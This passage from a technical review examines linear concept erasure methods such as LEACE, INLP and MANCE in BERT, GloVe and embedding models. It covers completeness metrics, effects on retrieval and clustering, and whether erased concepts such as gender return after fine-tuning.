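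For a property with two values, complete removal should make the validation probe give each value a probability of one half. If it gives one value the probability p, the completeness for that vector is

1 − 2|p − ½|.

A probe that is 90% confident after the edit gives a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 if the edit leaves the probabilities for another property unchanged and 0 if it changes them as much as possible. Reliability, the overall score, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores badly despite its perfect selectivity.

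Canby and colleagues tested BERT on subject–verb agreement with sentences from Wikipedia. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject. In "the boy with the keys … the door", for example, the missing verb has to agree with "boy". The property to leave unchanged was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". Canby and colleagues made the two properties independent in the data for the validation probes, so that a probe for one would not learn to rely on the other.

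They compared INLP and RLACE with methods that replace a property's value instead of removing it. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves each vector to the opposite side of their boundaries. FGSM changes a vector in the direction that most quickly alters the output of a neural network trained to detect the property. The table gives the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

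| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP and RLACE left the other noun's number mostly intact but did not neutralise the subject's number. A completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe's top prediction still had an average probability of about 84%. These two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

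Completeness can be low even if no information about the property survived, because the formula measures how confident the probe is, not whether it is right. Suppose a frozen probe in the four-point example predicts the concept from the score 10(X₂ − X₁), which equals 10Z. After LEACE the score is zero for every point, so completeness is 1. After mean projection the score is −10X₁, so the probe is almost certain about every point and completeness is close to zero, although its predictions are no better than chance.

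Completeness can also overstate how much has been erased. In the same example, one round of INLP makes this probe's score zero for every point, which gives a completeness of 1, but a new classifier can still get three of the four points right. Completeness depends on whether a frozen probe, trained on the original vectors, still responds as if the concept were present, while guardedness concerns the best linear classifier that anyone could train after erasure. Canby and colleagues used a frozen probe because the model under study is also frozen, and they wanted to know what it already uses.

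They give a similar explanation for the low scores of removal methods. Every English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence produces a vector for a subject without number, and the validation probes were never trained on such vectors. Switching the number produces a vector that does have a natural counterpart, since "boy" can become "boys". Concept scrubbing has the same difficulty as removal, because every word in normal text has a part of speech. The later layers of a scrubbed model receive vectors unlike any in their training, which may be why some models did worse than the unigram baseline.

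Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE or part of speech, so their scores do not show how precise the scrubbing edits were. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same measures on Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model, but tested only methods that switch a property. If the two concept values are equally common, LEACE gives every vector the same score on a least-squares probe fitted to the same data, so its completeness as measured by that probe would be perfect. A nonlinear probe could give a different result.

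### Specificity checks on narrower concepts

Belrose and colleagues called for scrubbing much narrower concepts than part of speech and measuring whether the network's behaviour changes in the expected way. An experiment in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) partly did this, although it edited single layers instead of scrubbing the whole network. It used LEACE to remove one direction each for negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) from BERT's vectors.

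The edits brought pairs of sentences that differed in the concept closer together. At layer 11, the relative reduction in distance was 0.099 for negation, 0.068 for sentiment and 0.031 for entailment. Random edits had almost no effect, with an average change of 0.001. Billa matched the random edits to LEACE by energy, a measure of edit size, which makes them a stricter control than a random projection matched only by rank.

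Billa then used a set of five tasks to check whether each edit affected the abilities it should affect and left the others alone. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks. The three failures have different implications:

- Erasing negation did not clearly impair the prediction of "not" and "never" in simple sentences. BERT's accuracy was 96.3% before the edit, and Billa considered the task too easy to reveal a drop.
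- Erasing negation improved a test of entailment on average across the deeper layers, when it should have made it worse. At layer 6 alone, accuracy fell from 59% to 45.7%, as expected.
- Erasing entailment changed the vectors more than the check allowed. Billa reports that their cosine similarity to the originals fell below the limit of 0.95 at three layers, but of the three values listed, 0.941, 0.953 and 0.964, only one is below it.

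Only the entailment failure concerns unwanted change to the vectors. In the two negation failures, expected effects did not appear, which casts doubt on the tasks or on whether BERT uses the erased direction. Billa treats the whole analysis as supporting evidence. The analysis suggests that removing one direction at one layer can be fairly specific. But scrubbing part of speech removes up to 17 directions at every layer, and the damage to the Pythia models shows that specificity at one layer may not carry over to the whole network.

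## Distances, neighbours and retrieval after erasure

Search engines and clustering programs compare vectors directly, by the distance or angle between them. If two projections have the same kernel, a linear head refitted after either one makes the same predictions. A nearest-neighbour search has no weights to refit, so its results can differ between the two projections.

### How the size of an edit relates to distances

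If LEACE or an orthogonal projection leaves the mean of the data unchanged, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors falls by twice the mean squared edit. This average is twice the total variance, which falls by exactly the mean squared edit. For an orthogonal projection, the fall in variance follows from Pythagoras' theorem. For LEACE, it holds because the part removed from each coordinate is uncorrelated with the part that remains. In the four-point example, the average squared distance falls from 6 to 4 after LEACE and from 6 to 2 after mean projection.

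The plot of gender accuracy against edit size in *LEACE* therefore implies that LEACE changed the average distance between BERT's vectors less than INLP or RLACE did when hiding gender. The plot may overstate the difference, because INLP and RLACE in their usual form also shift the mean of the data, which makes the edit larger without changing any distance.

The distance between particular pairs of points can change a lot even when the average distance changes little. An orthogonal projection never moves two points further apart, but LEACE can. In the four-point example, LEACE increases the distance between (−1, 0) and (1, 0) from 2 to 2.83 and reduces the distance between (1, 2) and (−1, −2) from 4.47 to 2.83. In the same example, LEACE doesn't change the distance between points with the same concept value, whereas mean projection brings them closer.

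INLP and mean projection are easier to compare because both are orthogonal projections. If INLP guards a two-valued concept, it has removed the direction that mean projection removes, and usually many others. Every pair of points is then at least as close together after INLP as after mean projection. This is consistent with Haghighatkhah and colleagues' report that mean projection changes the space less.

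### Word vectors after INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues checked how 35 rounds of INLP changed GloVe's word vectors. Their classifier separated male-biased, female-biased and neutral words, so each round could remove up to three directions, or up to 105 in total. They listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words before and after erasure, and concluded that the projection does not significantly damage the meanings the space encodes.

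However, the neighbour lists did change. After erasure, 76 of the 120 original neighbours were still among the three nearest. Ten words kept all three neighbours and one, "ta", lost all of them. Most of the replacements were sensible. "Couch" lost "sitting" and "bed" and gained "couches" and "loveseat", while "leaned" lost "smiled" and "glanced" and gained "leant" and "leaning". A few were worse. For example, "perpetual" gained "datejust", the name of a watch.

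They also compared the cosine similarity of word pairs with human ratings, using four standard tests. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well two rankings agree.

| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| WordSim-353, similarity | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| WordSim-353, relatedness | 0.599 | 0.698 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.728 |

Every score rose, which surprised the authors because a projection can only lose information. But unlike a trained classifier, which uses information selectively, cosine similarity adds up the contributions of all directions, including those irrelevant to the judgement.

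Suppose three coordinates stand for medicine, law and gender, and the vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "doctor", (1, 0, −1) for "nurse" and (0, 1, 1) for "judge". The cosine similarity of "doctor" is 0 with "nurse" and 0.5 with "judge". Erasing the gender coordinate changes these similarities to 1 and 0, which are closer to what a person would say, even though the vectors contain less information.

To explain the gain, Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that many words may have a large gender component unrelated to human judgements of similarity, but they did not test this. The gain might instead come from removing directions in which all words vary a lot, whether or not those directions are related to gender. A test could remove the same number of directions, carrying as much variance but no gender information, and check whether the scores still rise.

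Another possibility, based on the new neighbours, is that INLP may have weakened associations such as the one between "couch" and "sitting", leaving mostly words with similar meanings. This would help explain why SimLex-999, which is designed to measure similarity rather than association, showed the largest gain. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the relatedness score on WordSim-353 rose by almost as much.

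The effect on given names was much larger. Before erasure, the nearest neighbours of "robert" were "richard", "william" and "james". Afterwards, the nearest was "pattinson", an actor's surname. "Sophia" moved away from "anna", "lydia" and "julia" and towards "hagia", as in the Istanbul landmark. These shifts towards surnames and places suggest that INLP removed part of what marks a word as a given name as well as gender, probably because given names are among the most strongly gendered words. If it had removed only gender, one might expect the new neighbours of "robert" to include women's names.

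Preserving neighbours also preserves some of the bias. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the correlation, across a list of professions, between a profession's original gender bias and the share of originally biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours. INLP reduced this correlation only from 0.852 to 0.734. They give the example of "chemist", which can stay close to other scientific professions, many of which leaned male before the edit. But when they sorted the most biased words into two clusters, the overlap between the clusters and the two genders fell from 100% to 0.31%. INLP removed the main division between male-biased and female-biased words but left many of the smaller groups within each side together.

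### Finding the same document in another language

Erasure can also make a search more accurate. Suppose the first coordinate represents the subject of a legal case and the second represents the language of the text. A German summary of case A is at (0, 3), a French summary of the same case is at (0, −3), and a German summary of case B is at (2, 3). The German summary of case A is 2 away from the summary of case B and 6 away from the French summary of case A, so its nearest neighbour is about the wrong case. After erasing language, the two summaries of case A coincide, and the summary of case B is still 2 away.

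If the mean vectors of two languages differ by Δ, this adds |Δ|² to the average squared distance between a text in one language and a text in the other. Any erasure that linearly guards the language label removes this term.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, using ten embedding models with 22.7 million to 560 million parameters. These models turn a whole text into one vector. The researchers paired texts that describe the same event in different languages or from different sources, mixed in texts that had no partner, and used LEACE to erase the language or source from the vectors. They then measured recall at 1, the share of paired texts whose partner was the top search result.

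The texts included summaries of Swiss court decisions in three languages, summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal information services LexisNexis and Oyez, and news articles in English and other languages. The table shows recall at 1 before and after erasure for three of the ten models.

| Pairs of texts | MiniLM | Multilingual E5-large | Nomic-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.600 → 0.765 |
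| Swiss cases, German and French | 0.008 → 0.030 | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.596 → 0.767 |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | 0.040 → 0.260 | 0.831 → 0.983 | 0.968 → 0.979 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.254 → 0.384 |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | 0.651 → 0.693 | 0.636 → 0.791 | 0.770 → 0.820 |
| News, English and other languages | 0.150 → 0.277 | 0.436 → 0.592 | 0.637 → 0.651 |

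The largest gains came from the multilingual E5 models on German texts. These models had evidently encoded what the cases were about similarly in each language, but a large offset between the languages hid the match. MiniLM, which is not multilingual, gained little on the same texts, since erasing language cannot help a model encode the meaning of German text.

Fan and colleagues fitted each eraser to the same collection they searched. The fitting uses only the language or source labels, so it doesn't reveal which texts belong together. But it makes the group averages match exactly in that collection, so the results exclude the estimation error that would appear on new texts. The test is realistic for searching a fixed, labelled collection, because a researcher could fit the eraser the same way.

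Erasing the source also improved clustering. The researchers grouped newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills and executive orders into 21 clusters, and measured purity, the extent to which each cluster contains texts on a single topic. Purity rose for every model and every combination of sources, by between 0.001 and 0.192, but the highest purity after erasure was only 0.549.

The paper models each vector as a sum of parts for content, source, other influences and noise, and the edit removes the source part. In this model, if the network encodes content and source along overlapping directions, the edit can also distort the content part, and so the similarities between texts. The improvement in search results suggests that any such distortion mattered less here than the removal of the offset.

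Erasing the outlet with LEACE did not improve search in a collection of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles. With so many outlets, LEACE has many directions to remove, and an average over a few articles is a poor estimate of an outlet's direction. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into broader categories before erasure.

Results for searches with short queries are less encouraging. Zhiqi Huang, Puxuan Yu and colleagues had already used LEACE as a baseline for multilingual search in *Language Concept Erasure for Language-Invariant Dense Retrieval* (2024). Fan and colleagues describe the results as mixed and suggest two possible reasons. The models may already have performed close to their limit on the standard benchmarks, or erasure may suit matching a short query to a long document less well than matching two documents. The second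 reason is plausible in theory, because an eraser fitted to documents makes the average document the same across languages, but not necessarily the average query.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

Fan and colleagues also tested whether an eraser fitted to one collection harms searches in others. They fitted one eraser to bills and newspaper articles and another to court summaries from LexisNexis and Wikipedia. They applied both to vectors from MiniLM and an English version of E5-base, then ran 16 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Five were legal searches, three were news searches, and eight compared the similarity of sentence pairs with human ratings.

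Across the 64 comparisons, no score fell by more than 0.009, and the largest gain was 0.021. Both search quality and agreement with human ratings have a maximum of 1, so these changes are small.

The damage was probably so small because LEACE, with two sources, moves every vector along the same line, by an amount that depends only on its estimate of the text's source. If two texts have the same estimate, the distance between them does not change. Texts within most MTEB collections probably differ little on a distinction like the one between bills and newspapers.

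The test was therefore fairly mild. A harder one would use a task that depends on the erased attribute or on something closely correlated with it. A few of the 16 tasks also add little evidence. Two had scores close to zero before erasure, so those scores could hardly fall, and two versions of one benchmark had identical scores for every model and eraser.

Language erasure did similarly little harm in a separate test on 28 tasks that involve finding translations of sentences. With a larger E5 model, no score fell by more than 0.01, and the biggest gain was from 0.283 to 0.500. More than half of the scores changed by less than 0.01.

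A simpler method, which needs no labels, is to delete the first principal component, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In the German and French court summaries, this direction almost perfectly separates the two languages. On the US court summaries, deleting it worked as well as LEACE for the multilingual E5 models. For the pairs from LexisNexis and Wikipedia, E5-base reached a recall of 0.344 with this deletion and 0.341 with LEACE. MiniLM stayed at 0.231 with the deletion but rose to 0.313 with LEACE, presumably because its direction of greatest variance did not match the source.

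Deleting the component also ruined the unrelated legal searches. On one task about corporate lobbying, MiniLM's score fell from 0.864 to between 0.012 and 0.016. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that LEACE is safer. But one direction out of 384 seems unlikely to carry almost all the information needed for a search, especially since deleting it did not harm MiniLM's results on the court summaries. The collapse may have come from how the researchers applied the method to new data.

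### Edits that stay close to natural vectors

Even a small edit can produce a vector that the network would never compute from a real input. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) propose that such vectors explain much of the damage from erasure. They assume that natural representations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They hypothesize that if two edits hide a concept equally well, the one that stays on this surface will do less harm to other concepts.

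The smallest edit does not always produce the most natural data. In the four-point example, LEACE moves the points to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where there was no data before. Mean projection moves them twice as far in mean squared distance, but to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which are both original points.

To keep edits on the surface, Avitan and colleagues introduced manifold-aware concept erasure (MANCE). It repeats these steps for 60 rounds:

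1. For each vector, find its nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
2. Take the direction that most changes the output of a nonlinear probe for the concept, and keep only the part that lies within those local directions. Give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
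3. Move the vector along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

The method trains a new probe every eight rounds, and it can start from vectors that another eraser has already edited.

Avitan and colleagues tested it in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each concept had a control task, such as predicting profession for gender, whose accuracy the edit should preserve. The other 80 used vectors representing celebrity photographs. The researchers erased each of 40 attributes, such as smiling, and measured the effect on the five other attributes most correlated with it and on the five least correlated.

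They allowed control accuracy to fall by at most 1, 3, 5 or 10 percentage points. Within each limit, they chose the round that left the least information about the concept. The table gives the remaining leakage in the text settings, which is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, in percentage points. Each average covers only the settings in which the method stayed within the limit.

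| Largest allowed loss on the control task | INLP | INLP, then MANCE | LEACE | LEACE, then MANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15.2 | 1.8 | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 15.6 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 points | 16.0 | 1.1 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 points | 16.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 0.6 |

MANCE removed most of the information that a nonlinear probe could still find after INLP or LEACE. LEACE on its own stayed within the 1-point limit in 38 of the 39 settings, and INLP did in 36, so the table is not evidence that linear erasers harm other concepts. On average over the 13 models, LEACE changed control accuracy by 0.0 points for sycophancy, +0.2 for gender and +0.8 for safety. The improvement from MANCE was therefore almost entirely in hiding the concept from nonlinear probes, which LEACE was never designed to do.

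The comparison also favours methods with many rounds, because the researchers picked the best round on the same test data they used for the reported results. A method with 60 rounds therefore had many chances to land close to zero leakage by luck, while LEACE had only one.

Avitan and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by running the same procedure with and without keeping the edits on the surface. They used a version that starts with LEACE and a further projection that removes differences in how the two classes vary. With the edits kept on the surface, the procedure stayed within the 1-point limit in 33 of the 39 text settings and left an average leakage of 1.6 points. Without this restriction, it stayed within the limit in only 20 settings, and the average leakage was 5.7 points. At the 10-point limit, leakage was 0.0 points with the restriction and 9.8 without it.

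However, the two versions also differ in how far they move each vector. MANCE multiplies a vector's component along the chosen direction by a factor λ and subtracts the result. It chooses λ separately for each vector to keep the movement small, whereas the unrestricted version used the average of these factors, about 29, for every vector. For example, suppose MANCE moves two vectors by a distance of 1 each, and their components are 0.02 and 1. The factors are then 50 and 1, and using their average of 25.5 for both would move the first vector by 0.51 and the second by 25.5. The extra damage may therefore come from very large edits rather than from leaving the surface. A fairer control would move each vector as far as MANCE does, but in an unrestricted direction.

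All of these results rely on probes for labelled concepts, so they do not show whether the later layers of a language model handle MANCE's vectors better than LEACE's. MANCE also requires much more computation. In one gender test it took about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, compared with under four seconds for LEACE. Each new input requires another search for neighbours among the original vectors.

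The photographs were the hardest test of preservation because some control attributes were strongly correlated with the erased one. When the target was whether the person was male, for example, the most correlated controls included wearing lipstick and having no beard. With the five most correlated controls, LEACE stayed within the 1-point limit for only 20 of the 40 attributes, compared with 39 for the least correlated ones. The version of MANCE with both preliminary projections stayed within the limit for 19 with the most correlated controls, but it hid the concept better in those cases, with an average leakage of 0.5 points compared with 3.9 for LEACE.

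## Fine-tuning a model after erasure

Developers often adapt a pretrained model to a new task by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on examples of that task. If gender has been erased from the model, whether it can still learn the task and whether gender comes back depend on which weights the training changes and on what happens to the projection.

### Three set-ups

The mildest form of fine-tuning refits only the head. The projection and all the layers before it stay fixed, so the concept remains linearly guarded on the data used to fit the eraser, whatever the head learns. The guarantee can still fail on the new task's data. If the vectors for men and women differ along one direction in biographies and a slightly different one in film reviews, a projection fitted on the biographies leaves part of the difference in the review vectors.

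A second set-up trains all the weights but keeps the projection P as a fixed step between two layers. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. It projects out chosen directions during training. The projected vectors always stay in the range of P, but they can still encode the concept, because guardedness requires PΣ = 0 and the covariance Σ between the vectors and the concept changes whenever the earlier layers change.

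Even a tiny change can undo the guarantee. Suppose training adds ε(vᵀx)u to every vector x that enters the projection, where u and v are fixed vectors and ε is a small number. A rank-one change to the weights of a preceding linear layer has this effect. If the concept has two values and covariance s with the original vectors, its covariance with the projected vectors becomes

Ps + ε(vᵀs)Pu = ε(vᵀs)Pu.

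This is zero only if v is perpendicular to s or the projection deletes u. In the four-point example, LEACE copies the horizontal coordinate into the vertical one. If a preceding layer learns to output X₂ − X₁, which equals the concept Z, as its horizontal coordinate, LEACE maps every point to (Z, Z). A linear classifier can then predict the concept perfectly, even though the projection is still applied.

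In the remaining set-up, the projection no longer exists as a separate step. INLP and LEACE leave the model's weights alone, so someone who drops the projection before fine-tuning is simply fine-tuning the original model. The alternative is to merge the projection into the next layer by replacing that layer's weights V with VP. The model computes the same outputs as before, but the vectors entering the layer still contain the concept. After a weight update ΔV, the covariance of the layer's output with the concept is

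(VP + ΔV)s = ΔVs.

The layer can therefore start to use the concept from the first training step. Merging the projection into the preceding layer gives no lasting protection either, because later updates can move that layer's outputs outside the projection's range.

### When training has a reason to restore the concept

Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the new task, so it may restore information about gender if gender helps predict the labels. But if the task and the concept are correlated, linear information about the concept can return even when the network doesn't use it.

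In the earlier example, where 90% of the men and 10% of the women are professors, erasure lowers men's scores relative to those of women in the same profession. Fine-tuning will tend to undo this shift. If professors score d higher than other people and gender has no further effect, men score 0.8d higher than women on average. Anyone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender correctly 90% of the time, so anyone who sees the output of a perfect profession classifier can too.

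A probe that finds gender after fine-tuning may therefore be detecting only the profession. To check, a researcher has to test whether the probe can distinguish men from women within the same profession, and run the same test on a model fine-tuned without erasure, because fine-tuning changes bias by itself. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020), an early study of projections for sentence vectors, measured this change in BERT. On one test of gender bias, the effect size fell from 0.542 to −0.033 after fine-tuning on sentiment and to 0.288 after fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability. On a test with more than two groups, it rose from 0.035 to 1.200 and 0.243, respectively.

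One way to maintain linear guardedness is to refit the eraser on the current vectors as training proceeds, much as concept scrubbing refits it at each layer. The layers after the projection could still learn to use nonlinear traces of the concept.

### Benchmark scores after fine-tuning

The standard reference on performance is *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021). They applied several debiasing methods to four language models, fine-tuned the debiased models and tested them on GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that includes judging grammar, sentiment and entailment. For INLP, they trained the classifiers to distinguish among Wikipedia sentences with male words, female words or no gendered words. The scores are averages over three training runs.

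| Model | Rounds of INLP | GLUE average, no erasure | GLUE average, INLP | Average without WNLI, no erasure | Average without WNLI, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80 | 77.74 | 76.76 | 82.00 | 82.24 |
| ALBERT | 80 | 79.10 | 79.82 | 83.59 | 83.87 |
| RoBERTa | 80 | 81.28 | 81.22 | 84.40 | 84.33 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 73.01 | 73.06 | 76.74 | 77.03 |

Only BERT's average fell by more than a tenth of a point, and the whole drop comes from WNLI, a task with 71 test items. BERT's accuracy on WNLI fell from 43.66% to 32.86%, or about eight items per run. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the drop does not suggest that BERT lost a useful ability. Without WNLI, every model's average changed by less than 0.3 points.

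INLP had a much larger effect on the same models before fine-tuning. It raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, from 4.47 to 6.15, and GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 42.5. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn what it needs for a task. Alternatively, the erased directions may never have mattered for the GLUE tasks, since few of them depend on gender. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

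Meade and colleagues also do not state whether they kept the projection in place during fine-tuning. If they removed it, the INLP models were the same as the original models, and fine-tuning had no erasure to compensate for. They probably kept it, since they excluded another method from the GLUE test on the grounds that it leaves a model's representations unchanged. In that case, BERT adapted to losing up to 240 of its 768 dimensions.

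The study's largest drop in average score came from additional training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and involves no projection. ALBERT's average fell by 5.66 points, mostly because its score on grammatical acceptability fell from 55.51 to 12.37.

Applying the projection after fine-tuning, when the model can no longer adapt to it, seems to reduce task performance more. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, tried this on a BERT model that classified pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They found gender directions by comparing the vectors of sentences that differed only in gender. Removing one direction from the final sentence vector lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 84.6%. Removing only part of each vector's component along that direction lowered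 it to 88.5%.

The setting with the fairest predictions also edited earlier layers. It raised the share of cases in which the model gave the same answer for both genders from 9.8% to 81%, with an accuracy of 83.7%. In the study by Meade and colleagues, BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a similar task, was 84.50% without erasure and 84.81% when it was fine-tuned after INLP. The two studies removed different directions and used different data, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier finding that frozen heads lose more performance than refitted ones.

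### What an average can hide

A benchmark average can understate the damage if erasure affects only a few test items. If an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points on a fifth of the items and leaves the rest unchanged, the average falls by only 1 point. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, looked for this effect in GLUE. They debiased BERT during fine-tuning and separately scored items containing female, male or occupational words.

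The experiments covered three methods, but not INLP or LEACE. The first used more dropout. The second, counterfactual data augmentation, added copies of the training sentences with the gendered words swapped. The third, context debiasing, used orthogonal projections during training to remove gender from the hidden vectors. The table gives the average change in score across the nine tasks, in points.

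| Method | All items | Female words | Male words | Occupational words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual augmentation | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context debiasing | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

Results for every method and task were worse on items with female words than on the full set. Counterfactual augmentation had the largest effect, perhaps because swapping words mechanically produces false sentences such as "He gets pregnant".

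The consistency of the pattern is more convincing than the size of the differences. On the sentiment task, augmentation lowered accuracy by 0.81 points on the 187 items with female words, a difference of one or two items. The paper also reports that 5,371 of the 5,463 items in a question-answering task contain male words, which would be surprising unless the search counted the "he" in words like "the". If so, many items in the groups have nothing to do with gender, and longer texts are more likely to be included, so part of the extra loss might be due to length.

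Meade and colleagues' stable averages do not rule out that INLP damages performance on texts about men and women. Measuring any such damage would require scoring those texts separately.

### Whether the concept returns

GLUE scores don't show whether gender information returned during fine-tuning, and Meade and colleagues measured bias only before fine-tuning. Few studies have tested this directly with INLP or LEACE, so most of the evidence comes from related methods. *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) notes that debiasing with projections such as INLP cannot guarantee that bias won't return after fine-tuning.

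Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, provide the most direct evidence that a removed concept does return. They debiased seven language models with dropout, counterfactual augmentation and an earlier form of context debiasing, then fine-tuned all the weights on tasks such as predicting occupations in *Bias in Bios*. The debiased models gradually relearned social biases, which the paper attributes to unfair associations in the training texts and to biased labels. Debiasing changed the weights in a separate phase of training, so the study resembles the set-up in which no projection remains active. However, it measured biased behaviour, which can return even if the same linear directions do not.

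Dawkins and colleagues found that bias measured before fine-tuning correlated only weakly with bias afterwards. Across 76 versions of BERT, nearly all with different projections, the rank correlation between stereotyping in the general model and fairness on the entailment task was 0.04.

An experiment with LEACE tests the other route, in which layers after the projection learn to use nonlinear traces. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) used LEACE to erase the class labels from the pixels of image datasets, then trained networks to predict those labels, so training directly rewarded the use of any label information that remained.

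LEACE slowed learning but did not prevent it. The table gives results for normalised images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The measure is the area under the curve of validation loss against training set size, so a lower number means the labels were easier to learn.

| Network | Original images | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 |
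| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Swin V2, a vision transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 |

The increase was 19% for the feedforward network but 2% for ConvNeXt V2, which is within the reported uncertainty. Widening the networks beyond about 500 to 1,000 neurons did not make the erased data easier to learn. The experiment shows that networks can learn from what linear erasure leaves behind. This bears on the question Belrose and colleagues left open about training under an erasure constraint. But the edited images were fixed inputs, so the experiment did not test whether earlier layers can adapt to get around a projection.

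Quirke and Belrose also tried a stronger eraser that makes the classes' covariances equal, as well as their means. Because this eraser uses each image's label to edit the image, it can add information about the label, as Oracle LEACE can. ConvNeXt V2 learned to use this information, and its score fell from 5.09 to 1.67, so the erased data were much easier to learn than the originals.

Deliberate retraining can quickly bring back a concept erased from an image generator. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports a test of six versions of Stable Diffusion, each with Van Gogh's style erased by a different method, none of them LEACE. The researchers froze each model and trained small added matrices of rank 4 on 2,000 images in that style. They then scored how well the style stayed erased, giving lower scores the more often a detector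 found it. After 100 training steps, five of the models scored between 0% and 18.5%. The sixth, which used a method called AdvUnlearn, fell from 92% to 72.5%.
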